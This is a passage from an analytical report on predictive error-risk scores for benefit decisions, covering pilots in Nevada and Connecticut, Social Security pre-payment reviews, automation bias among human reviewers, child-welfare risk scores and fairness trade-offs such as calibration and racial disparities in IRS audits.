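Nevada's published results come from SAS, which sells the state its scoring system. According to SAS (2026), caseworkers who followed up the scores from the first two months identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments. A state official hopes that the system and a separate programme of income checks will together lower the error rate by "up to two percent", which presumably means two percentage points.

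The company's announcement also allows a rough check on that hope. It puts Nevada's possible federal bill at $52 million a year. If that is the 5 percent share for states with error rates between 6 and 8 percent, Nevada issues about $1.04 billion in benefits a year, or $87 million a month. The $130,000 in errors that the caseworkers found is 0.15 percent of the monthly total. To lower its error rate by two percentage points, the state would have to prevent about $1.7 million in errors every month, 13 times that amount.

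The announcement doesn't say how many cases staff reviewed, how many flags were false or how many underpayments staff found. Without those numbers, the $130,000 could have come from an excellent score or from a great many reviews. Two months is also a short time, and the system may well find more as it collects data.

### A randomized trial in Connecticut

Connecticut is running the study that the other states lack. Yale researchers Lollo and Wallace registered it in August 2026. They plan to compare about 1,250 reviews chosen by the state's current method with about 1,250 chosen by their predictive models.

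Each week a computer randomly splits the newly certified cases into two halves, and does the same with the recertified cases. In the control half, staff use the Case Review List, which puts cases with benefits of $400 or more first. They can also pick a case that looks questionable, so the trial compares the models with the judgement of experienced staff as well as with a crude rule. In the other half, reviewers get the 60 cases that score highest on two models, one that predicts errors and one that predicts whether a review could fix them. Every selected case gets the same review of all income and expenses.

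The main outcome is the average size, in dollars, of the change a review makes to the benefit, counting increases and decreases alike. The researchers will also compare how many reviews change the benefit at all and how many change it by at least $58, the federal tolerance in fiscal 2026.

The trial is large enough to detect a difference of $12 per case, which the registration describes as a 50 percent improvement. That implies the researchers expect the current method to correct about $24 per case. If the models raised this to $32, a one-third gain that most states would welcome, the trial could easily miss it. The trial can detect a smaller relative change in the share of cases that change, a rise of 3.8 percentage points, or 30 percent. Larger benefits leave room for larger errors, so the current method might find fewer mistakes than the models but correct nearly as many dollars.

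The design is much stronger than a before-and-after comparison because cases are randomly assigned to each method. But if the models do better, the trial won't show whether that is because they predict errors or because they predict which errors reviewers can fix. It also can't measure sensitivity, since nobody will audit the cases that neither method selects. And Connecticut reviews cases after it has issued the benefit, so even a clear advantage for the models wouldn't show how well the scores work when a household is waiting for its first payment.

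There are no results yet. The reviews run until December 31, 2026, and the trial ends in March 2027.

### Social Security's reviews before payment

Larger-scale evidence comes from disability claims rather than SNAP. State agencies decide most of these claims for the US Social Security Administration (SSA), and federal reviewers recheck many of the approved claims before the first payment, in what SSA calls a *pre-effectuation review*. The law already required federal reviews of the state agencies' decisions when GAO's *Social Security* recommended shifting money from rechecks of existing beneficiaries to "a more cost-effective targeted review" of new awards. Congress passed legislation to that effect in 1990.

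The law now requires SSA to review at least half of the awards to adults. SSA's *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2025), part of the agency's staff manual, explains that a predictive model identifies the awards most likely to be incorrect and draws a random sample from them. SSA's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* gives the results for fiscal 2024, and SSA reported similar ones for the year before:

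| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Awards reviewed | 317,921 | 354,496 |
| Returned to the state agency for correction | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| Expected to become denials | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Expected to remain denials after appeals | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Cost, including appeals | $68 million | $74 million |
| Estimated lifetime savings | $824 million | $919 million |
| Savings per dollar spent | $12 | $12 |

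(The money also covers a few thousand reviews of people already on benefits.)

A yield of 0.9 percent would be poor in SNAP, where errors worth $600 each would mean preventing about $5 of harm per review. It is worthwhile for SSA because a disability award may last for decades and bring health insurance. Each denial that is upheld through the appeals saves the government roughly $290,000, while a review costs about $200. The programme would break even if one review in 1,400 led to a lasting denial, and about one in 110 does. The returns are lower for Supplemental Security Income, at about $3 saved per dollar spent.

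As in Wisconsin, many of the defects reviewers find don't change the outcome. About 60 percent of the returned awards remain awards, for instance because the state agency only has to collect missing medical evidence. The report for fiscal 2024 states that reviewers found no deficiency in 98.3 percent of the awards under Social Security's main disability programme, but that figure is the share whose outcome SSA didn't expect to change. Reviewers returned 4.4 percent of the awards as deficient.

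It is hard to tell how much of this success is due to the model. When an agency has to review half of its awards, even a perfect model, which put every wrong award into that half, would find only twice as many errors as a random draw. The annual reports don't give an error rate for the other half, so we can't tell how close SSA's model comes to that. SSA reviewed 62 percent of the awards that followed a state's reconsideration of its own refusal, compared with 50 percent of first-time awards, and returned slightly more of them (4.7 percent against 4.0). This hints that the model works, though the difference is small.

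The low yield also doesn't prove that nearly all awards are right. The studies that Benitez-Silva and colleagues compared put the share of wrong awards at around 20 percent, more than ten times the share that these reviews overturn. The standard of review may explain the gap. In 1994 GAO found that SSA's quality reviews were set up to detect only judgements about eligibility that were clearly wrong. If that is still true, the savings come from the clearest mistakes, and reviewers leave doubtful awards in place. That may be sensible, since reasonable people disagree about who is able to work, but a model trained on the reviews' findings would learn to predict only clear mistakes.

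The reviewers' changes are open to dispute. SSA expects about 45 percent of the claimants who lose an award this way to win it back on appeal, some with new evidence and others because the reviewer was wrong. Both groups go without benefits while they appeal, and the savings figure leaves out the harm this does them. It also leaves out any gain from state staff becoming more careful when they see their mistakes.

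Savings are also the wrong measure for the other kind of error, refusing benefits to someone who is entitled to them. SSA uses a similar model to choose refusals for a "targeted denial review", but the law doesn't require these reviews and their number varies. State agencies must correct any defects found, but these don't count against their accuracy scores. SNAP has the same imbalance, since states currently face no penalty for wrongly refusing or ending a household's benefits, according to Digital Government Hub.

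SSA has checked its reviews of later stages less systematically. In 2017 GAO examined five types of quality review that SSA used for judges' decisions on appeals. Several had similar goals and could cover the same claims. SSA had spent at least $11 million on the reviews in fiscal 2016 but had never evaluated whether they worked. It had also cut back two of the five that year to move staff to the case backlog. SSA agreed to carry out an evaluation.

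### Wrong awards and people who recover

SSA also uses statistical models to choose cases for *continuing disability reviews*, which establish whether people already on benefits are still disabled. As SSA described them in 2012, these models estimate the chance that a person's health has improved, so they are not further evidence for error-risk scores. Their main inputs are the person's age, the type of impairment, the time on benefits and the number of earlier full medical reviews.

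A roofer who breaks his back in 2020, qualifies for benefits and is fit for work again by 2024 should get a high score, although the 2020 decision was right. Now suppose SSA gave benefits to someone with mild, permanent back pain who could have worked all along. That award was wrong from the start, but because her condition won't improve, her score may be low even if the model predicts recovery perfectly.

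SSA gives a full medical review to people whose scores indicate a high chance of improvement. It mails those with a low chance six short questions about recent work, treatment and health, and orders a full review only if the answers suggest an improvement. This spares many people an examination and lets SSA clear cases that it could never review in full. Even so, GAO reported a backlog of more than 900,000 continuing reviews in fiscal 2014.

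With a backlog of that size, the order of the cases matters. In 2016 GAO found that SSA didn't choose continuing reviews in a way that would save the most money. SSA first did the reviews that law or agency policy required, such as those for babies who qualified partly because of low birth weight, and then used its models to pick the rest. The chance of recovery isn't enough to rank cases by savings. If a 35-year-old and a 63-year-old are equally likely to have recovered, stopping the younger person's benefits could save decades of payments, while the older person would soon have moved to a retirement pension anyway.

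## Do human reviewers correct what they are sent?

Suppose a score flags 60 percent of an agency's wrong decisions, and reviewers fix half of the wrong decisions they see. Together they correct 30 percent of the errors, and the other 70 percent still reach households. In general,

share of errors that remain = 1 − (sensitivity × e)

where e is the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong decision, as in the cost rule. With a better score that flagged 80 percent of the errors, 60 percent would remain. With the old score and reviewers who fixed 80 percent of what they saw, 52 percent would remain.

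Reviewers can also add errors. Suppose the agency makes 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong, and the score flags 60 of the wrong ones along with 140 correct ones. Reviewers fix 30 of the errors. If they wrongly change 5 percent of the 140 correct decisions, they add seven errors, and the review removes 23 overall. At 20 percent, they add 28, and the review removes only two.

| What goes wrong | Example | What might help |
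|---|---|---|
| The reviewer accepts a wrong decision | She approves a plausible draft without opening the pay stub | Making a correction as easy as an approval |
| She changes a right decision | A high score convinces her that income is missing, so she counts a job that ended in March | Requiring a document to support any change |
| She can't tell | The household never mentioned a second job | Newer wage data, or a phone call |
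| She runs out of time | The hold expires before she opens the file, as often happened in Utah | Fewer flags or more staff |

Most agencies' records do not distinguish between approvals that result from carelessness, haste or lack of information, although these problems need different remedies.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output and to discount information that contradicts it. A reviewer may follow bad advice, for example by changing a correct wage because an AI flag treated a two-week pay stub as a month's pay. She may also overlook whatever the computer didn't flag, for example by checking the flagged wages but not the rent. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is to ignore good advice after seeing the computer make mistakes.

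The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they already had a more favorable view of AI. Many benefits systems probably also make correcting a draft harder than approving it, since approval may take one click while a change means filling in another screen.

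Experiments like this may exaggerate the problem for trained staff. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine paid online participants to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a stranger would commit another crime. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work, and the few studies that did find bias among such experts found much weaker evidence of it. But a supervisor with a quota of files and no feedback on her mistakes may also have little reason to check carefully. Recent experiments on benefits staff are hard to find, so the closest evidence comes from child welfare.

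### Wrong scores on a child abuse hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a model has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from the family's records. The county later discovered that a fault had been giving the model wrong inputs, often a zero in place of the family's real history. Staff had therefore been seeing some wrong scores without knowing it.

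De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with staff's decisions, using data on 11,802 reports. Staff often recognised when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. The investigators who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports and for 15 percent of the others, so the hotline staff's suspicions were usually well founded. According to Allegheny County (2024), those investigators never see the score, so it couldn't have influenced their findings.

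Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Reports with a score in the top range carried a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. They investigated 66 percent of all reports with the label and 57 percent of those that had it by mistake. Below the top range, they investigated reports scored too high about as often as correctly scored ones.

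The test was fairly easy, because most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. The researchers also compared staff's choices mainly with the model's corrected score, which can itself be wrong about a family. They think staff did well partly because staff could still hear the caller's account and check the original records, which had the correct history. Staff had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed, an advantage that disappears as people leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced hotline workers followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had worked without scores.

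### What staff do with a score they can see

In Douglas County, Colorado, by contrast, risk scores rarely changed what child welfare teams did. The teams discuss each report of maltreatment, and for a randomized trial the county gave only some of them a score for the chance that the child would be removed from home within two years. Those teams were supposed to open the score only after an initial discussion. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports and found only two cases in which the score changed what a team did, both with high scores (16 and 20 out of 20).

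Teams welcomed a score that agreed with them and never questioned it. If it disagreed, they usually explained it away, for instance by saying that the model gave too much weight to old history or didn't use the current report. The second complaint was accurate. Teams also ignored scores in the middle of the 1-to-20 range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also displayed the chance of removal, which was below 5 percent for scores under 9 and 35 percent for a score of 20, but the teams discussed only the score.

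The researchers also found no statistical association between scores and decisions, but this is weak evidence because there were so few reports. Their estimate is compatible with the odds of an investigation at a score of 20 being anywhere from about a sixth to about three times the odds at a score of 1. The recordings also date from soon after the tool's launch, when few staff knew how it worked.

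A much larger dataset gave only slightly clearer results. In a large county in the western United States, teams could see the score in morning meetings but, because of a technical limitation, not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) used this as a natural experiment in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*. They report that the score made teams less likely to investigate low-risk reports, had little effect on decisions about high-risk ones, and lost its influence over time.

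The study has about 130,000 observations, but its main regressions use 6,845. Its abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, but the researchers acknowledge that they could not make that comparison because unreliable timestamps kept them from telling morning from afternoon meetings before the launch. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average risk was the same. That gap is in the opposite direction to the effect they estimate, so the two sets of meetings may have differed in ways unrelated to the score.

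When the display changed from orange to red, teams investigated more often, even though reports just above and just below the cutoff had almost the same risk. Most of the other colour changes made no difference to how often they investigated. An agency should therefore choose the point at which a flag turns red as carefully as it chooses a review threshold.

Two randomized trials had more encouraging results. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied 4,681 cases and found that children had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries if the team handling their report could see a score. These teams didn't investigate more reports overall, or more of the high-scoring ones, but they were better at choosing which to investigate. Notes from their meetings suggest that seeing the score led them to pay attention to information it didn't include, such as recent changes in the family.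 *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) randomized 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest risk and changed little for the rest, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment.

### What carries over to benefit decisions

These scores predict harm to children, mostly by predicting whether the authorities will remove a child from home. They don't estimate whether a decision is wrong, so none of the percentages above can be used as e in a benefits office. It still seems reasonable to expect that benefits reviewers will also catch more faults if they can see the original documents, and that they won't know what to do with a score in the middle of the range.

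In Allegheny County, hotline staff could correct for a score that was too low because a person handled every call. That is the county's most reassuring result, but it doesn't apply to an agency that reviews only high-scoring decisions, which has to rely on random audits to find errors in the rest.

Checking a benefit also differs from predicting a family's future because there is usually a correct amount that someone can work out. Researchers disagree about whether this makes automation bias more likely. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that much of the research on automation bias concerns tasks with a knowable answer, such as diagnosing a fault, and that algorithm aversion is found mostly in forecasting. But in the 2025 survey, most of the studies that found automation bias involved forecasting.

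### The case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that governments use reviewers as an excuse. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a computer, some require that staff be able to overrule the computer, and some demand "meaningful" oversight without defining it. He first objects that people can't do what these policies expect. He cites police in London who judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were, and American judges who often overruled recommendations to release defendants, with harsher results for Black defendants.

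Green's second objection is therefore that requiring oversight that doesn't work makes a faulty system look safe and shifts the blame from the officials who bought it to the junior employee who clicked "approve". He also thinks frequent overrides are a bad sign. If an agency trusts a tool so little that staff must keep correcting it, the agency should repair the tool or stop using it. He would require agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval before adopting an algorithm.

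The child welfare trials are the best evidence against the view that human discretion only adds mistakes. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. That comparison rests on modelling, because the county couldn't legally or practically let the algorithm decide by itself. The trial also tested a tool that worked, so it provides little evidence about whether the teams would have noticed a broken one. Still, the benefit to children was measured in a real comparison under normal working conditions.

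Green is too pessimistic about what trained people can do with good information and a well-designed process. But his demand for evidence is hard to dispute. A randomized trial provides the kind of evidence he asks for, which most agencies that use reviewers to reassure the public lack.

### Ways to design a review

| Design | Evidence for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the score from the reviewer | Allegheny County's investigators judge families without it | The reviewer can't adjust her effort to the risk |
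| Show the score | Better outcomes in two randomized trials, almost no effect in the Douglas County transcripts | Staff may defer to it or ignore it |
| Show the reason for a flag | Mixed, and mostly from laboratory studies | A convincing reason can be wrong |
| Decide first, then see the score | Douglas County's teams kept their own judgement | They rarely changed their minds |
| Plant known errors | No published field test in benefits | Takes time, and the errors may be unrealistically easy |
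| Have a second reader check a sample | SNAP's federal re-reviews find errors that states missed | Both readers may miss the same errors |

A benefits agency can use the score to choose cases for review without showing it to the reviewer. She should still see any specific discrepancy, such as a pay stub that doesn't match the wages entered, because she can confirm it in a minute.

Such a discrepancy differs from an explanation of how a model reached its score. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong advice more. If the screen lists "household size and earnings" as the reason a case is risky, a reviewer can't check whether that reasoning is sound. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that if staff in Allegheny County had been shown the model's inputs, they might have noticed the zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records.

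Haim and Vaithianathan suggest treating a high score as a presumption that staff can override with written reasons. That could work if supervisors read the reasons and reject entries like the "N/A" that some workers in Virginia typed to dismiss alerts.

An agency cannot tell how well its reviewers do from how often they agree with the computer. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias by the rate of agreement, and some of the guidance that Green surveyed treats frequent agreement as proof of rubber-stamping. Suppose 10 of 100 drafts are wrong. A perfect reviewer changes those 10 and agrees with the other 90. A reviewer who changes 10 drafts at random also agrees with 90, but on average she fixes one error and creates nine, leaving 18 of the 100 decisions wrong.

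*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) has a better design. Its participants, from the US Military Academy and the general public, identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, see advice that is randomly right or wrong, and then confirm or revise their answer. The researchers can therefore count how often participants change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing bad advice. An agency could run the same exercise with old case files whose correct answers it knows.

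Planting errors in the ordinary queue is more realistic, because reviewers don't know which files are tests. If an agency plants 50 wrong drafts and reviewers fix 30, its estimate of e is 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 46 to 74 percent. At 10 minutes a file, reviewing the 50 drafts takes just over eight hours of staff time. The planted errors should copy real ones that auditors found, in the same proportions, and the agency has to make sure that no test draft leads to a payment. It should also tell staff in advance that it plants errors.

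A second reader makes it possible to estimate missed errors without inventing cases. Suppose two supervisors separately review the same 500 awards. One finds 40 errors, the other finds 50, and 25 are on both lists. The first supervisor found half of the second one's errors, so she probably catches about half of all errors, which would make the total about 80. Together they found 65, which leaves about 15 that both missed. The true number is probably higher, because some errors, such as an undisclosed job, are hard for both of them to find. The method also fails if the second supervisor can see the first one's verdict, because she may just agree with it.

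### How false alarms teach reviewers to stop looking

Reviewers learn from their own cases whether flags are worth their time. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied on an algorithm less after seeing it repeat a mistake. If 40 percent of flagged decisions are wrong, a reviewer will almost never see 20 flags in a row without an error. If 10 percent are wrong, any given 20 flags have a 12 percent chance of containing no error, so a busy reviewer will see such a run quite often.

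Precision, the share of flags that point to real errors, can fall because the agency is making fewer errors. For example, reviewers might at first get 100 flags a week, of which 40 are right, and fix 32 of the errors. Better training then prevents most mistakes, so only 10 flags in 100 are right. The reviewers get bored with correct files, start to skim, and fix only three errors. Because the agency's records count only the errors that reviewers fix, they show a precision of 3 percent instead of the true 10 percent. A manager might reasonably conclude from those records that the score has stopped working and switch it off.

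The agency can raise the review threshold so that reviewers get fewer flags and a larger share of them are correct. It can also mix in planted errors, so that reviewers find errors often enough to stay alert. Either way, it should check precision with a few thorough re-reviews before concluding that the score is at fault.

### How rubber-stamped reviews corrupt the error record

Errors that reviewers miss do more lasting damage if the agency retrains its score on the reviewers' decisions. Suppose 1,000 draft awards have a calibrated score of 30 percent, so that 300 are wrong. Reviewers find 150 of the errors and approve the other 850 awards. If the agency records every approved award as correct, the retrained model will score similar awards at 15 percent. With a review threshold of 20 percent, those awards will skip review, and the agency will issue 300 wrong awards per 1,000 instead of 150.

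An ordinary test won't reveal the problem. If the agency compares the new score with the reviewers' findings, the predicted and recorded error rates will both be 15 percent, so the score will look perfectly calibrated.

The bias also varies by type of error. Suppose half of the 300 errors are typing mistakes, of which reviewers find 120, and half are undisclosed jobs, of which they find 30. The new model will slightly underestimate the risk of a typing mistake but will put the risk of an undisclosed job at a fifth of its true level. It will then send reviewers more of the errors they already find easily.

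Reviewers who defer to the score distort the record in the other direction. If a high score leads them to change a correct decision, the agency records an error that never existed, and the retrained model gives similar cases higher scores. Allegheny County avoids some of this by hiding the score from the staff who make the later findings. Its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) relies on this when it reports that a larger share of investigated children turned out to need help after the tool's launch. The investigators didn't know the scores, so deference to them couldn't have caused the increase.

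A SNAP agency could do the same by hiding both the score and the first reviewer's verdict from its QC auditors, and training the model mainly on the auditors' findings. It can still use ordinary reviews if it knows e, the share of errors that reviewers catch. If e is 50 percent, dividing the 15 percent error rate that reviewers find by e gives the true rate of 30 percent, although the agency would need a separate e for typing mistakes and for undisclosed jobs. The agency can record a correction as an error if a document supports it. It should count an approval as evidence of a correct award only if the reviewer completed the check, and should record a 20-second approval as "not checked".

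## Which people are reviewed more, and which errors are missed?

A score can be calibrated for the whole caseload but miscalibrated for groups within it. Suppose 2,000 awards have a score of 10 percent. Half went to households with wages, and auditors find that 140 of those 1,000 awards (14 percent) are wrong. The other half went to households without wages, and 60 of those (6 percent) are wrong. The overall error rate is 200 in 2,000, or 10 percent, so a reliability diagram for the whole caseload would not show the miscalibration.

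The review threshold determines whom the mistake affects. At a threshold of 8 percent, staff review all 2,000 awards, including 1,000 with a true risk of only 6 percent. At 12 percent, they review none, and 140 errors go out to households whose true risk of 14 percent should have triggered a review.

*Calibration within groups* is the stricter requirement that the score be right in each group separately:

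P(decision is wrong | score = s, group = g) = s, for every score s and every group g

This problem is easy to fix because the model can use wages as an input. An agency may not be allowed to use race as an input, but it can still test for a gap between racial groups and then look for a permitted input, such as the number of employers, that explains the gap.

The test needs enough audits from each group. With 200 from each, an agency would detect a gap between rates of 6 and 14 percent about three times in four, but with 50 from each, only about one time in four. Thorn and colleagues split the guide's 100 made-up cases by whether the household has children. The tool flagged 8 of the 38 wrong decisions in households with children and none of the 12 in households without. This difference could be due to chance, because a tool that picked eight of the 50 errors at random would pick all eight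 from households with children about 9 percent of the time. The researchers warn that a test may find no significant difference only because the sample was too small.

### Groups within groups

A score can be calibrated within a few broad groups and still hide large differences in risk within each group. An agency could give every self-employed household a score of 15 percent, the average for that group, and be perfectly calibrated for the self-employed. But a bookkeeper with tidy accounts and a true risk of 5 percent would then get the same reviews as a street trader with a risk of 25 percent. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues more generally that calibration is not enough to make scores accurate or decisions equitable.

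*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed *multicalibration*, which requires a score to be calibrated, to within a small error α, in every group in a large collection of overlapping groups. The developer chooses the collection, such as every group that a small decision tree can pick out. The algorithm looks for a group and a score range where predictions and outcomes differ, adjusts those scores, and repeats until no large gap is left. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this need not make the predictions less accurate overall.

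The difficulty is the number of groups. Ten yes/no facts about a household define 3,360 groups that share four particular answers, and an agency that does 1,200 random audits a year might find 120 errors across all of them. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) also reports that practitioners often struggle to define the groups, and its method needs only a list of features. Boosted trees use those features to find where the existing score is too high or too low and correct it, in several rounds, until the predictions stop improving on held-out data.

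Meta uses the method in hundreds of models. In live tests, it beat Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. These are the company's own results, and its models make more than a million predictions a second, so it has far more data than a benefits agency. A state would do better to choose six or eight large groups in advance and check those properly.

### When calibration and equal error rates conflict

Even a score that is calibrated in every group can burden one group more than another. In the invented example below, every award has an error-risk score of either 5 or 30 percent, and staff review those that score 30. Both scores exactly match the actual error rates in both groups.

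| | Households with wages | Households without wages |
|---|---|---|
| Awards | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Base rate of errors | 20% | 10% |
| Reviewed (score of 30%) | 600, of which 180 are wrong | 200, of which 60 are wrong |
| Not reviewed (score of 5%) | 400, of which 20 are wrong | 800, of which 40 are wrong |
| Precision | 30% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Share of correct awards that staff review | 53% | 16% |
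| Average score of a wrong award | 27.5% | 20% |
| Average score of a correct award | 18% | 9% |

Among people whose awards are correct, wage earners are more than three times as likely to be reviewed as those without wages. When an award is wrong, the error is four times as likely to be missed if the household has no wages.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that no better-designed score could remove both gaps. They show that a score can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The conditions are calibration within groups, the same average score for wrong decisions in both groups, and the same average score for correct decisions in both groups. The proof covers any way of assigning scores, so returning to human judgement doesn't avoid the problem.

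Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows where the conflict comes from with a single equation. In the terms used here,

share of correct decisions flagged = base odds × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × sensitivity

where the base odds are the base rate divided by one minus the base rate. For the wage earners this gives 0.25 × 2.33 × 0.9, or 53 percent. If precision and sensitivity are the same in two groups but the base odds differ, the left side has to differ too. Raising the sensitivity for households without wages to 90 percent would still leave 23 percent of their correct awards flagged, compared with 53 percent for wage earners.

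The dispute behind both papers was about COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica found that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have been rated high risk as white defendants who didn't. The company replied that a high rating was equally reliable for both races. Both claims could be true because 51 percent of the Black defendants in the Florida data reoffended, compared with 39 percent of the white defendants. Chouldechova's analysis supports both claims.

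### What an agency doesn't have to accept

A benefits agency can change the base rates, which the theorem treats as fixed. If confusing questions about pay cause half of the wage earners' errors, clearer questions would bring their base rate down to 10 percent, the same as everyone else's, and the conflict would disappear. Better wage data would also help by bringing the score closer to perfect prediction.

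The theorem is also less restrictive if the agency accepts small gaps between groups. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues show that many possible models come within a few percentage points of equality on precision and both error rates, even when base rates differ moderately. In their experiments on five real datasets, this was often easier when the organisation could act on only a few cases. That is encouraging for agencies that review 5 percent of their decisions, but the gaps are small partly because the rates themselves are small. Suppose precision is 40 percent and sensitivity 20 percent in both groups, with base rates of 10 and 20 percent. Staff would review 3.3 percent of the correct awards in the first group and 7.5 percent in the second. The gap is about four points, yet people in the second group are more than twice as likely to face a needless review.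 An agency should therefore publish the ratio as well as the difference.

An agency could also choose to equalise one rate at the expense of another. To catch 90 percent of the errors in households without wages, the agency in the table would have to review awards that score as low as 5 percent. At that score, staff do 20 reviews for every error, compared with about three at a score of 30 percent. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how a review affects people. Chouldechova's analysis of unequal harm covers only cases where a high score brings a stricter penalty, and she notes that some tools direct help to the people they rate as high risk. If reviews mostly correct underpayments, the main concern is the group whose errors staff miss, but if they mostly delay food, it is the group that staff review needlessly.

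Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that unequal error rates aren't necessarily a sign of discrimination. In their example, a forecaster gives one city an 80 percent chance of rain each day and another a 20 percent chance, and both forecasts are correct. Sunny days still get worse forecasts in the rainy city than in the dry one, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny. The argument is sound if the two rates of rain are real. In a benefits office, somebody has to establish that the recorded difference in error rates isn't caused by which cases staff chose to check.

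### Old suspicions in the error record

Suppose staff distrust self-employed applicants, so they review half of 1,000 self-employed awards and a tenth of 1,000 others. Ten percent of the awards in each group are wrong. If reviewers catch every error in the awards they check, they will record 50 errors among the self-employed and 10 among the rest. A developer who treats unreviewed awards as correct will then train a model to put the risk of error at 5 percent for the self-employed and 1 percent for everyone else. If the agency sends the awards with the highest scores to review, the self-employed will make up an even larger share of the errors recorded next year.

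Testing the scores against the same record won't expose the bias, just as it won't expose rubber-stamped reviews. Multicalibration won't expose it either. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues designed multicalibration to counter discrimination that arises while a model learns, and they say that bias already in the data is a separate problem. Random audits, which address selective labels, also address this bias, provided that auditors examine everyone's case equally closely.

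Other groups are flagged more often because their cases are harder to get right. Of the 15 SNAP agencies that were using a tool when Thorn and colleagues surveyed them, 10 included earnings among the criteria, 10 included self-employment and nine included household size. None had considered race, ethnicity, sex, education or citizenship. But even an honest and careful family of six with two hourly jobs has more figures that someone could get wrong than a pensioner living alone. Higher risk justifies some of this extra attention but may not justify all of it. In the public QC records, errors above the tolerance were less common among the self-employed than among people with ordinary jobs.

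The same households also get reviewed repeatedly. A household that recertifies every six months and keeps the features that gave it a high score may go through ten reviews in five years, even if its award was right every time. A yearly report on the share of correct awards that staff reviewed wouldn't show this repetition.

### What a review costs the household

A false alarm does not burden the household if a supervisor only rereads the file before payment. Thorn and colleagues point out that this would change if the state responded to a flag with a longer interview or a demand for more documents.

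A rough calculation shows how extra paperwork could cancel out the gains from review. Suppose a state flags 100 draft awards, of which 10 are too low by $100 a month, 20 are too high and 70 are right. Reviewers correct half of the errors, so five underpaid families gain $600 each over six months, or $3,000 in total. Suppose also that every review requires a new letter from an employer, and that a family that can't get one loses $300 a month for the two months it takes to reapply successfully. If five of the 70 families with correct awards (about 7 percent) can't get the letter, they lose $3,000 in total, as much as the underpaid families gained.

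That leaves out the days of waiting, the unpaid time off work to collect papers, and the money the state saves on overpayments. It does suggest that staff should check the file and the state's own data first, and write to the household only if a specific discrepancy remains that could change the benefit.

### Race and tax audits in the United States

Tax audits provide the best measured case of unequal scrutiny. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined about 148 million returns for 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the chance that the taxpayer was Black, and tested the method against voter records from North Carolina. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other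 taxpayers.

Much of the gap was among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low-paid workers. By the more cautious of two estimates, the IRS audited 3.00 percent of Black claimants and 1.04 percent of others. A largely automated programme picked about three-quarters of these audits, using rules and risk scores. It was meant to find people who didn't qualify for the credits they claimed, so it rated the claim on the return. This is closer to scoring a decision than to rating a person's risk of fraud.

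The IRS audited Black claimants more often than others who had underreported by similar amounts, even though race wasn't an input. To find out why, the researchers took EITC returns from the IRS's random audits, where the correct answers were known, and simulated other ways of choosing which to audit. Each method selected the same overall share of returns.

| How the returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreporting on the chosen returns |
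|---|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual choices | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Highest predicted overclaim of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Highest predicted underreporting of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

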